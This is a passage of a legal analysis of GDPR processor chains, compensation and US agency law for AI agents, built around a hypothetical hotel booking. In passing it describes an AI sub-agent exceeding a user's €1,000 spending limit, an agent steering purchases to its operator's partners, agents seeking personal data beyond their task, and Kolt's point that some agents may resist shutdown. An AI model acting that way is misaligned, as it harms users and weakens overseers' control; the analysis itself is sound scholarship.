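If Arden runs the model and Northway's assistant sends it text and documents, Arden processes Maya's data. Arden is a processor if it uses the data only to produce the answers Northway asked for. As with the cloud provider, this is true even though Arden is the larger company and wrote the contract. Being paid doesn't give Arden its own purpose for using the data. Arden can choose its own chips and software, but Northway has to approve the essential means, including how long Arden keeps the data.

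Suppose Arden keeps Maya's conversation and passport scan to train its next model. Arden is then using the data for its own purpose. The AEPD gives retraining a language model as an example of a use unrelated to the original controller's. Arden becomes a controller for keeping the data and training on them, so it needs its own lawful ground and has to answer to Maya directly.

If Northway had not allowed this, Arden also broke the law by going beyond its instructions, a situation covered by Article 28(10). In the Board's example, a client engaged a marketing company as a processor, and the company decided to use the client's customer database to develop its own business as well. This made the company a controller for that use and put it in breach of the GDPR.

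If Northway instead agreed to the training, perhaps in return for a lower price, Arden has kept to the contract, but Northway has decided to give its customers' data to another controller. Northway needs a lawful ground to do this and has to tell Maya. Under *Fashion ID*, the two firms could well be joint controllers for collecting the data and sending them to Arden, because Northway built Arden's model into its service and both benefit from the transfer. The discount alone would not make them joint controllers, since the Board regards mutual benefit only as an indication of joint control. Arden alone would be the controller for the later training, unless Northway also helped decide how to do it.

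The case is less obvious when Arden's software allows training by default and Northway never switched that setting off. Northway could argue that it made no decision and so did less than the company in *Wirtschaftsakademie*, which had actively chosen parameters for the statistics. But the Court's broader reasoning still counts against Northway, because it chose to use the service on those terms.

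Maya has few direct rights against Arden until it does something for its own benefit, however much Arden's training shaped the assistant's behaviour. The controller test measures influence over the use of personal data, so a developer can have great influence over what an AI agent does and still be only a processor, or have no role under data-protection law.

### Can anyone find the purpose when an agent chooses its own steps?

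The role test assumes that someone knows what they want the data for, which is less certain when an AI agent is involved. The law firm Freshfields, in *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent processes personal data as it reads calendars, searches other systems and sends messages, and no human decides on any of the steps. If the agent then looks up a client's medical appointments to find a convenient time, it is hard to say who determined the purpose of that search.

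The ICO accepts much of this objection. As agents become more capable and work in less predictable settings, it is harder to specify fully what a user wants. An agent may seek out new personal data without the person's knowledge, or use data for a purpose other than the one an organisation collected them for. Developers and deployers do not fully control this behaviour, but they decide whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. They must also set a clear purpose before processing begins.

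The Board's treatment of long chains of processing supports this reply. Steps that look unconnected can still form a single set of operations with a common purpose. The calendar search, the medical appointments and the messages can all serve the purpose of rescheduling meetings, which was chosen by the company that deployed the agent. The company may well have broken the law by letting the agent use medical information for that purpose, but it can't claim that no one was the controller.

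The Board presumes that an organisation controls the processing its employees do as part of its activities. In exceptional cases, an employee exceeds the authority the organisation gave by taking data for private ends, such as starting a rival business. An AI agent has no legal existence apart from the organisation, so the organisation is less able to deny responsibility when an agent departs from its task than when an employee does.

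## What do data-protection rules say when an agent passes data down the chain?

Controllers often hire processors, and processors often hire other firms to do part of the work. Article 28 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) sets conditions for each hire. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, explains that processors need the controller's consent to subcontract so that there is a chain of accountability.

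In a simple example, Maya is travelling for work, her employer is the controller, and Northway is its processor. If Sela uses the passport scan only to book the room, Sela is a sub-processor.

On Maya's private trip, Northway is the controller and needs nobody's permission to hire Sela. It must still make sure that Sela offers sufficient guarantees of proper data protection, and it must have a written contract with Sela. The permission rule would apply only if Sela's sub-agent recruited another firm.

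### Permission, contract and liability

Under Article 28(2), a processor needs the controller's prior written authorisation, either specific or general, to engage another processor. With a specific authorisation, the employer names Sela and the job it may do. With a general one, Northway can propose firms itself, but it must tell the employer before it adds or replaces a sub-processor, so the employer can object.

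Article 28(4) requires Northway to bind Sela, by contract or another legal act, to the same data-protection obligations that Northway owes the employer. If Sela fails to meet them, Northway remains fully liable to the employer. Agency law has a comparable rule for legal subagents. Article 28(4) makes Northway liable only to the employer, as controller, so it gives Maya no claim of her own.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Sela becomes a controller when it reuses the passport scan for its own marketing, as Arden would if it trained a model on the scan without permission. The rule depends only on what Sela does with the data, so it applies even if software picked Sela seconds earlier.

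Article 28(10) might also apply to Northway. If its assistant sends a passport scan to a firm the employer hasn't approved, Northway has in effect made a decision about essential means that was the employer's to make. But Article 28(10) refers to purposes and means together, and the purpose is still to book Maya's room, so Northway could argue that it remains a processor that has broken the rules.

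### How far down the controller has to check

In July 2024 Denmark's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board whether a controller must identify every firm in a chain or only the first line of sub-processors. The Board replied in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. Processors should volunteer this information and keep it up to date.

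The controller may need the names to respond to a data breach several links away, or to contact a sub-processor directly if the firm in between becomes insolvent. It also needs them when people ask who received their data. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that people can ask for the actual identity of the recipients, unless the recipients are impossible to identify or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If Maya asks who received her passport scan, her employer can't normally just answer "a booking agent".

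Whatever the level of risk, the controller must also verify that each firm offers sufficient guarantees. The employer can rely on what Northway tells it about Sela, but should ask for more if the information seems incomplete or wrong, and should check more thoroughly if the processing is high-risk. The Board expects the employer only to check samples of the contracts between the firms further down, and to ask for a particular contract when there is reason for doubt, such as a breach at the sub-processor.

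The controller still has the final decision on each sub-processor, even if Northway chose the firm and vouched for it. A controller that has done all these checks can still be responsible for other GDPR breaches in the processing it controls.

If the registry records which firm runs each agent in a chain, the firms' names should be easy to collect. It is much harder to decide in seconds whether an unfamiliar firm can be trusted with a passport scan.

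### When the assistant finds Sela during the task

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control, points out that AI agents can discover other agents while they run. This makes it impractical to govern their permissions with methods that assume a fixed set of situations. Common discovery protocols make it easier for agents to find each other, and Freshfields notes that these protocols also multiply the points at which software can access or share personal data.

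Suppose Northway's assistant finds Sela in the registry and sends the scan two seconds later. If the employer requires specific authorisation, the assistant can't treat silence as approval, because the Board says an unanswered request counts as a refusal. If the employer has given a general authorisation, Northway has to announce Sela in advance and allow enough time for an objection. The GDPR doesn't say how long that is, but two seconds gives a person little chance to object. SEQ Legal, in a commentary on Article 28(2), calls the provision puzzling and asks what counts as an opportunity to object.

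The employer could give a broader permission beforehand, but would have to know what it was permitting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the impact assessments the GDPR requires for risky processing, because it is hard to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process or for what purposes.

The required contract between Northway and Sela is also missing. It must set out the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of data and the categories of people concerned. It must also bind Sela to act only on documented instructions, keep the data confidential, and delete or return them when the work ends. Northway and Sela may have exchanged only requests and replies. Even if Sela's terms of service cover these points, those terms must match in substance what Northway promised the employer, and Sela has never seen those promises.

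The AEPD warns that an agent could also give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a service such as news.

A log entry made after the booking doesn't count as the notice that Article 28(2) requires, because by then the employer can no longer prevent the hand-over. The entry may still help if the scan leaks, as long as it identifies a firm and not just a sub-agent's technical address.

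Northway probably can't escape liability for Sela by pointing out that they had no contract. Otherwise a processor that ignored the rules would be better off than one that followed them. But without a contract it is less clear what Sela had to do, beyond the duties the GDPR itself places on processors.

### Which repairs satisfy Article 28?

The clearest way to satisfy Article 28(2) is to attach a list of approved sub-processors to the employer's contract with Northway. The assistant can then choose any firm on the list while it works, because the employer has already agreed to all of them. Northway still needs a suitable contract with each firm.

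Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* describes how software could enforce such a list, with a travel assistant as the example. Before any data leaves the system, a gate checks for a rule that covers the purpose and the recipient. The rule for a hotel-booking service allows the city, dates and room type, and removes the passport number. If no rule covers the recipient, the gate sends nothing. Navaie acknowledges that the gate adds delay and can block legitimate work when it fails.

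The gate would have blocked Sela as an unknown firm. If Sela had been on the list, the gate would have let it search for rooms without Maya's passport. A sub-agent that receives no information about an identifiable person isn't processing personal data, so Article 28 doesn't apply to it. The assistant could therefore use unfamiliar agents for the search and give Maya's details only to the hotel it books.

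Standard terms that software accepts could solve much of the contract problem. Article 28(9) allows contracts in electronic form, and Article 28(6) lets the parties use standard clauses adopted by the European Commission or a regulator. A registry could require all members to accept these clauses when they join, and the agents could then add the details of each task, such as the type of data and the deletion date. Article 28 doesn't require a person to read the finished contract, but contract and agency law would decide whether an agent's acceptance binds Northway.

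Even so, one set of terms may not suit everyone. If one of Northway's business customers insists on deletion within a day and another allows a month, the registry's terms must either require deletion within a day or vary by customer. Good terms also don't prove good security. The Board says contractual clauses alone can't show that a firm has put its guarantees into practice. Article 28(5) lets a firm use an approved certification as part of the proof, so a registry that admitted only certified firms would have stronger evidence that their guarantees are sound.

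In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Navaie proposes sending notice of a new sub-processor when the change happens, instead of in a quarterly email. This satisfies Article 28(2) of the GDPR only if the notice arrives before the sub-processor receives the data and leaves the employer time to object. The employer could use software to approve any certified firm that keeps data in the EU and refuse the rest. Because the GDPR sets no minimum period, even an instant automatic refusal might count as a genuine objection.

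The Board's opinion makes this harder to defend for sensitive documents. Under the opinion, selection criteria supplement a general authorisation, and the controller decides on each specific sub-processor. An employer could say that it made that decision when it wrote its software's rules. That seems reasonable for low-risk data, where the Board accepts lighter checks, but much less so for a passport scan.

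Limiting the depth of the chain makes the other repairs more manageable. If each agent can recruit three others and the chain can go three levels deep, one request can involve 39 sub-agents (3 + 9 + 27), and the employer needs contact details for every firm behind them. With one level, there are at most three sub-agents. But a limit doesn't satisfy any part of Article 28 by itself, because even a single sub-processor needs permission.

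Role assignments also have to stay up to date. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, note that controller and processor roles may shift while several agents process data. Navaie proposes keeping a live map of who has which role at each stage, backed by a contract rule for deciding the role when it varies from one request to the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider deploying an agent for a business client must document its own role, and calls this a legal analysis, not a technical one.

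A good map could give the employer the up-to-date list of names that the Board expects. It doesn't authorise anyone to receive data, though.

### Maya's claim for €500

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of the regulation. A controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage the processing causes. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

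If several firms are responsible for damage caused by the same processing, each is liable for the entire amount. A firm that pays in full can then claim back the other firms' shares from them.

Suppose Northway's assistant engages Sela without the employer's permission, the scan leaks after Maya's work trip, and a court awards her €500. The shares in the table are invented, because a real court would have to decide how responsible each firm was.

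| What Sela did | Employer's final share | Northway's final share | Sela's final share | Whom Maya can claim €500 from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions and protected the scan properly | €100 | €400 | €0 | Employer or Northway |
| Followed instructions on use but stored the scan carelessly | €100 | €150 | €250 | Any of the three |
| Used the scan for marketing, and the court treats everything as the same processing | €50 | €100 | €350 | Any of the three |
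| Used the scan for marketing, and the court treats the marketing as separate | €0 | €0 | €500 | Sela only |

If Sela followed its instructions and had proper security, it owes nothing, even if the scan leaked from its servers. Northway could be liable because it engaged Sela without permission, which breaks a rule for processors. It could argue that the scan might just as easily have leaked from an approved firm, but it would have more trouble explaining why its assistant sent a passport scan to a firm that only needed to find a room. If the employer put no limits on where the assistant could send passports, it would struggle to prove that it was not in any way responsible. If the employer pays Maya her €500, it can recover €400 from Northway. If Northway is insolvent, the employer bears that loss and Maya keeps the full amount.

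If Sela stored the scan carelessly, it breached its own security duty as a processor. An employer that compensates Maya can claim €150 from Northway and €250 from Sela. It should instead be able to recover the full €400 from Northway, because Article 28(4) makes Northway liable to it for Sela's failures. Northway could then pursue Sela.

Once Sela uses the scan for marketing, it is liable as a controller. Whether the employer and Northway are still liable to Maya is less certain. A court could hold that the hand-over and the marketing were part of the same processing, since Sela had the scan only because Northway's assistant sent it. It could also separate the stages, as the Court of Justice did in *Fashion ID*, and find that the employer and Northway had no part in the marketing. Sela's worse conduct would then leave Maya with only Sela to claim from, even if Sela was abroad or had no money.

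On Sela's private trip, Northway would be the controller. With no employer to share the cost, it would bear the whole €500 if she had done nothing wrong.

If Maya claims compensation under Article 82, the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate, as the Court of Justice held in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024). If she sues several firms together, the court can divide the award among them straight away as long as she receives full compensation, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *article 82*.

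### Beyond personal data

Much of this could apply to other tasks that AI agents delegate. A law could require a firm to get its customer's permission before its agent passes work to another company, and make the firm answer to the customer for that company's failures. It could also let a victim recover the full loss from any responsible firm. None of these rules would require treating an AI agent as a legal person.

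The GDPR itself doesn't go that far, because Article 28(4) passes only data-protection obligations down the chain. Sela should therefore have had a duty to delete the scan but not to respect the €1,000 limit. Compensation under Article 82 requires a breach of the GDPR, and overpaying for a hotel room isn't one. The stranger could argue that cancelling a booking in their name unlawfully altered their personal data, but that would be an awkward basis for claiming €600 for a lost room.

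*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that data-protection law settles who is liable for the processing, but not whether the agent's action was authorised, proportionate or reversible.

Technical controls could cover some of these actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing an agent's authority at each hand-over, so that no agent can delegate more than it has, and checking that authority again before every privileged action. If the assistant had given Sela a payment credential capped at €1,000, the €2,400 booking would have failed even though nobody told Sela about the limit.

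*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that firms set the scope for delegation in a legal instrument before any sub-agent exists. Each sub-agent's credential would derive from the one above it, so a single revocation would cancel them all. Revocation works better for money than for data, because revoking Sela's credential would stop its next payment but wouldn't recover a passport scan it had already copied.

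## When does an AI agent's act bind the person it acts for?

Maya may get compensation under data-protection law for the leak of her passport scan, but not the €1,400 she paid above her limit. Whether she can recover that depends first on whether she has to honour a €2,400 booking that software made against her instructions. When a person makes the booking, the law of agency decides this, and its rules vary by country. Lawyers in the United States usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it.

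### How a person becomes a legal agent

Section 1.01 of the Restatement, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows that they want another person to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees. If Maya asks Tom, who runs a travel agency, to book her a room and he accepts, Tom becomes her legal agent.

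Maya's control over Tom doesn't have to be close. The Restatement accepts that no principal controls a legal agent perfectly, and it expects Tom to work out, within reason, what Maya wants. In return, he must follow her lawful instructions, take proper care, tell her what she would want to know, and put her interests before his own in everything connected with the booking. This last duty, called loyalty, means Maya doesn't have to forbid in advance every way Tom could profit at her expense.

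### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Tom has actual authority to do what Maya told him to do and anything else he can reasonably take her instructions to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the implied part of this authority with an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The boss set a deadline but no price limit, so probably has to accept the cost. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a similar example with a $100 spending limit. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may owe the extra $50.

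That settles the matter between boss and assistant, but the courier company couldn't have known about the limit. Apparent authority protects the other party to a deal if it reasonably believes that the legal agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. For example, when a bar's owner appoints a manager, a drinks supplier can usually hold the bar to the manager's orders, even if the owner has privately told the manager to stop ordering. A stranger who merely claims to be the manager can't bind the bar. Desai and Riedl point out that without apparent authority, principals could keep the good bargains their legal agents made and disown the bad ones.

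Through ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act after the deal may have to treat the act as authorised. If an employee buys a van without permission and the owner finds out but keeps driving it, the business has to pay for it.

Who is bound also depends on whether the other party knows who the principal is. If Tom has authority and tells the hotel he is booking for Maya, the contract is normally between Maya and the hotel alone. If he withholds her name, or doesn't say he is booking for someone else, the hotel can hold him to the contract as well.

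### Software as an instrument

Northway's assistant can't take Tom's place in these rules. Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", like a telephone. Desai and Riedl add that an agency relationship needs the consent of both sides, and software can't consent.

Kolt points out that the drafters qualified this rule with the words "at present" and cited only one article in support, although other scholars had already argued the opposite. He still describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents under current law.

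Software can still form contracts under the instrument rule. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts for the people who use them. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* treats this as well settled, including for AI agents that shop or book travel. But the law firm FKKS thinks it is unclear when a consumer has authorised an AI agent to bind them. Both can be right, because the Act allows a contract to be formed without a human approving the particular deal, but it doesn't establish that the user had asked for that deal.

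Taken literally, the instrument rule is harder on users than agency law. Maya can argue that Tom had no authority if he overspends, but if a program is only her instrument, whatever it orders is her own order, as if she had typed the wrong number into a form. It's also unclear whose instrument Northway's assistant is, because Maya gave it the task but Northway built and runs it.

Stern and Greenwood offer a way around this. The software can't be a legal agent, but the firm that operates it might be, since a company is a legal person. Maya could argue that Northway agreed to act on her behalf and under her control when it accepted her task. A court would look at how she set up the assistant and at the terms she agreed to. Some firms already state in their terms that they act as the customer's legal agent. Others may prefer to be independent contractors to avoid a legal agent's strict duties,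 but their dealings with customers would have to match that description.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract?

If the law treats a program's order as the user's own, the user may still be able to escape the contract by proving a mistake. *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how difficult that can be. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, so its software could no longer obtain outside market prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades.

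Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, one party can escape a contract if the other knew about the mistake when the contract was made. No one at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. According to IMDA, the majority held that the court should look at what the programmer knew when writing the program. B2C2's programmer hadn't known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have considered whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to see the trades as a serious error.

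The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic: they always responded to the same input in the same way. IMDA doubts that the majority's test suits AI agents, which can make choices their programmers never considered. Under that test, a firm could deny responsibility because nobody there had expected the AI agent to do what it did. But the minority's test makes contracts less certain, because the outcome depends on what a judge later finds commercially reasonable.

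The minority's test seems better suited to AI agents, at least for extreme prices. It doesn't require anyone to reconstruct what a developer thought about a transaction years after training. For a price that is merely high, the two tests will often lead to the same result.

### Answering for wrongs

An agent's authority to make a deal helps determine whether the contract binds the principal, but a principal can be liable for an accident that nobody authorised. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a person hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits someone's car. If the mover is an employee, the employer's liability for the collision depends mainly on whether the trip was part of the job.

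*Moffatt v Air Canada* is a tort case, though it is often cited as one about an AI agent's authority. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website incorrectly told a customer that he could get a discount on a bereavement fare. The airline refused to give him the discount. It argued before a civil tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. In its 2024 decision, the tribunal said this argument suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. According to FKKS's summary, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

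The customer won because Air Canada had carelessly given him wrong information, which is called negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal therefore didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to offer a discount. The case was also easier than Maya's in one respect, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to speak to its own customers. In Maya's booking, three companies and two AI agents stand between her and the hotel.

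*Mobley v Workday* is the most important American case so far on whether a software vendor can be a legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. The companies all rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. US employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but their definition of an employer can include an employer's agent.

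In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let stand the claim that it was the employers' agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

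FKKS describes the software as the employers' agent, which would conflict with the instrument rule. But *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, by another law firm, Maynard Nexsen, describes Workday itself as the alleged agent. So the case fits Stern and Greenwood's suggestion that the firm behind the software can be the legal agent, although Workday's alleged principals are employers, not the applicants it screened.

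The court has not yet decided whether Workday was a legal agent or whether it discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. According to the law firm FMG, in June 2026 the court let some disability claims proceed on the allegation that the software may rely on signs such as gaps in employment. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse wider class actions. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer switches on and configures the features. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

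If Mobley wins on this theory, vendors that make decisions for their customers could be directly liable under discrimination law. The ruling wouldn't settle whether a customer has to honour a contract that a vendor's software made.

### Does agency law suit software?

Agency law works partly because a legal agent has something to lose. Kolt argues that most of its methods for controlling agents work poorly on AI agents. Principals can motivate people with pay or penalties, but money doesn't necessarily motivate an AI agent. Programming it to respond to money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of an AI agent's failures also come from incompetence, which rewards for good behaviour don't fix.

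Monitoring is difficult too, because AI agents can act faster than people can follow and do work that people struggle to judge. Other AI agents could monitor them, but these may have the same faults, and people may trust the arrangement too much. Enforcement is also difficult, because shutting down an agent can be costly once a business relies on it, and some agents may be able to resist. It's also unclear how anyone could fine or disgrace software.

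Kolt's objections are strong reasons not to rely on disciplining the software, but they are much weaker against making Northway the legal agent, because Northway has money, a reputation and customers who can leave. Kolt himself wants liability to fall on those who design, operate and use AI agents.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, don't want to apply agency law directly to software either. They use it to identify problems that engineers need to solve. Agency law and AI engineering both have to deal with instructions that can't cover every situation. The law's solution is implied authority. The nearest equivalent in AI is value alignment, which includes training a model to act as its user would want when the instructions are incomplete. Desai and Riedl mention a shopping bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Someone who sends an assistant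 out for eggs usually expects a sensible price, but what counts as sensible changes during a shortage.

They find that computer science has neglected loyalty and the people an AI agent deals with. In one of their examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, but a human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Northway's preference for partner hotels carries the same risk.

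The seller may not know who the principal is or how much the AI agent may spend. Desai and Riedl think software could handle this better than people, because a system can require an AI agent to disclose both facts before a deal goes through. If the hotel's booking system had received Maya's €1,000 limit, the hotel could hardly have believed that she had authorised €2,400. But Sela's sub-agent could have disclosed the limit only if Northway's assistant had passed it on.

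Other writers would extend agency law to AI. Chopra and White, whose 2011 book Kolt cites, suggest that AI agents could be "constructive agents". On one reading of their work, the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

Hyperdimensional proposes to keep treating AI models as tools and let judges adapt agency law to them case by case. Users would be responsible for what their AI models do, unless a model wildly exceeds the scope set by the user agreement, its standing instructions and the user's prompts. The newsletter gives the example of asking an AI agent to book a flight. The agent might buy a ticket from an airline's website or, at the other extreme, kidnap the son of an airline's chief executive and demand tickets as ransom. Paying €2,400 instead of €1,000 falls between these, and the proposal doesn't make clear whether Maya or a company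 would bear the loss.

Principals aren't liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law helps least when software is furthest out of control. Kolt illustrates this deeper difficulty with a passage from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. If Tom exceeds his authority, the hotel can at least sue him. It can't sue an AI agent, so any reform that excuses Maya when the agent exceeds its authority has to name a company for the hotel to sue instead.

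### Does Maya have to honour the €2,400 booking?

Suppose a court applies the Restatement's rules and treats Northway as Maya's legal agent. Northway had no actual authority to spend €2,400, because Maya had set a limit of €1,000 and implied authority can't override an express limit. Northway can't claim it didn't know about the limit, because Maya gave it to Northway's assistant.

The hotel would rely on apparent authority. It received a booking in a real traveller's name with working payment details, and travellers don't usually tell hotels their budget. However, its belief that Maya had authorised the booking must come from something she did. She chose a service that books rooms and gave it her passport and payment details, which is a little like appointing a manager to run a bar. But the hotel dealt with Sela, and Maya had never heard of Sela. The passport scan doesn't prove much either,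 because a thief could have one.

The strength of the hotel's case therefore depends partly on whether Northway could appoint Sela as a legal subagent. If it could, the hotel can probably hold Maya to the €2,400. If Sela booked without saying that it was acting for a customer, the hotel may also be able to hold Sela to the contract.

If the court instead treats the software as Maya's own instrument, the hotel doesn't need to prove apparent authority. If Maya argued that the price was a mistake, she would probably fail under either test from *Quoine*. The programmer of the hotel's system knew nothing about her limit, and a reasonable hotelier wouldn't find a €2,400 booking strange if that was the advertised price. Maya would have a much better case under the minority's test if a fault had turned the price into €240,000.

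Maya could also ratify the booking by staying in the room once she knows the price. If she wants to reject it, she should object as soon as she finds out, even though the room is non-refundable. If she succeeds, the hotel should return her money and could then claim against whoever said they had her authority, because under the Restatement a person who makes a contract for someone else normally guarantees that they have the power to.

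### Can she recover €1,400 from Northway?

The hotel's belief doesn't affect Maya's claim against Northway. A legal agent who ignores a spending limit has broken an instruction, even if apparent authority makes the contract valid. By the same reasoning as in Riedl and Desai's courier example, Northway would owe Maya the difference between €2,400 and €1,000. The table shows how the claim changes with the court's findings.

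| Finding | Maya and the hotel | Maya's claim against Northway |
|---|---|---|
| Northway is her legal agent and had apparent authority | She must honour the booking | €1,400 for exceeding her limit |
| Northway is her legal agent, had no authority, and she rejects the room | The hotel should refund €2,400 | No overpayment to recover, but perhaps the extra cost of finding another room |
| Northway is her legal agent, had no authority, and she stays knowing the price | She has probably ratified the booking | €1,400 if she stayed only to avoid losing her money, but a weaker claim if she simply liked the room |
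| The software is her own instrument | She must honour the booking unless she can prove a mistake | Up to €1,400, if Northway broke its contract with her or was careless |

The third row reflects an exception in the Restatement. Ratification usually also protects the legal agent from the principal, but not when the principal ratified to avoid a loss. Maya, for example, may have stayed only because she had already paid for a non-refundable room. Northway could still argue that a court should reduce her award because she received a better room. She could reply that she had never wanted to pay for one.

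As the last row shows, Maya doesn't need agency law to sue Northway. She has a contract with the company, and a court could find that it included a promise to book within her limit. After *Moffatt*, Northway is unlikely to succeed by blaming the assistant as a separate party.

Its terms of service are a bigger obstacle, because they may describe Northway as an independent contractor, warn that AI agents make mistakes and exclude liability for the results. IMDA's working group worried that every firm in a chain would rely on disclaimers like these, leaving the user with most of the risk. Singapore and some other jurisdictions limit such disclaimers, so the outcome may depend on which country's law applies.

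Even where the law allows broad disclaimers, Northway is in a weaker position than a firm whose AI agent did something nobody could have predicted, because Northway's assistant failed to pass on the limit. That failure would also make it hard for Northway to recover the €1,400 from Sela.

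## Who answers for a sub-agent under agency law?

Maya's claim against Northway has so far rested on Northway's own mistake, because its assistant never passed on her €1,000 limit. Suppose instead that the assistant passed the limit on and Sela's sub-agent ignored it. Northway's software then did what she asked, and she never dealt with Sela. Whether Northway still owes her €1,400 depends on the capacity in which Sela acted.

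Kleinberger (2011) notes that only people and organisations can fill the roles that follow. An AI sub-agent that Northway creates on its own servers is therefore part of Northway's equipment. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes sub-agents that an AI agent creates from existing ones it delegates work to. For existing sub-agents, it matters whether anyone authorised the delegation.

### When may Northway appoint Sela?

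Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a legal subagent as a person whom a legal agent appoints to do work the legal agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the legal subagent's conduct. So if Northway agreed to book Maya's room and appointed Sela to do it, Northway owes Maya the €1,400 even though its own software made no mistake.

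Sela is also Maya's legal agent. It has to follow her lawful instructions, and under section 8.05 it may not use her confidential information for its own purposes. Using the passport scan for marketing therefore breaches a duty to her under agency law as well as data-protection law. Not every country gives her a direct claim against Sela. According to Legal Guide's *Liability and Delegation*, under Irish law a legal subagent that has no contract with the principal owes its duties to the appointing agent, who answers to the principal. Maya would then have to claim from Northway.

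Northway can appoint Sela only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Maya said nothing about other firms, so Northway would have to show that it reasonably believed she would accept one. Travel agencies often book through other companies, which supports that belief. But it is harder to argue that Maya would have accepted an unfamiliar firm from a public registry and let it have her passport.

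California's Civil Code is more specific. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349*, unless the principal forbids it, a legal agent can delegate in four situations:

- the act is purely mechanical
- the legal agent can't do it, but the other person lawfully can
- local custom allows it
- the principal has specially authorised it

Looking up room prices might be mechanical, but choosing a non-refundable room takes judgement. To delegate that choice, Northway would probably need to rely on custom or get Maya's permission.

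If Northway had no authority to appoint Sela, Sela is legally Northway's agent and Maya "has no connection" with Sela (Counsel Stack, *California § 2350*, 2026). The hotel then can't use the appointment to hold Maya to the booking. It might still hold her to it under section 2.05 of the Restatement if it relied on a booking in her name and she knew about the booking but took no reasonable steps to correct the mistake.

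### What if Maya chose Sela herself?

A principal can appoint several legal agents, and these co-agents don't normally answer for one another. When a shop manager hires a cashier, both work for the shop's owner. The manager doesn't have to repay money that the cashier loses, because the manager agreed to run the shop and hire staff, not to work the till.

The New Mexico case *Moser v Bertram* concerned two real estate salespeople who worked under the same broker. Lee was working with Moser, while Bertram represented the seller of a property. Moser argued that everyone working for the broker shared the broker's duties to every client (NMOneSource). The court disagreed, holding that a client who engages a salesperson also engages the broker above them, but that one salesperson's duties don't extend to another (Caselaw Access Project). The exception is a salesperson who is at fault in appointing,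 supervising or cooperating with the other.

If Maya had compared booking services, picked Sela and told Northway to use it, Sela would be a co-agent. Northway wouldn't owe her €1,400 for Sela's overspending unless Northway was also at fault, for example because its assistant saw the €2,400 price and let the booking proceed. The outcome is less clear if the assistant shows her three services and she clicks on Sela. A court could decide that she appointed Sela herself, or that she permitted Northway to appoint it, which would leave Northway responsible.

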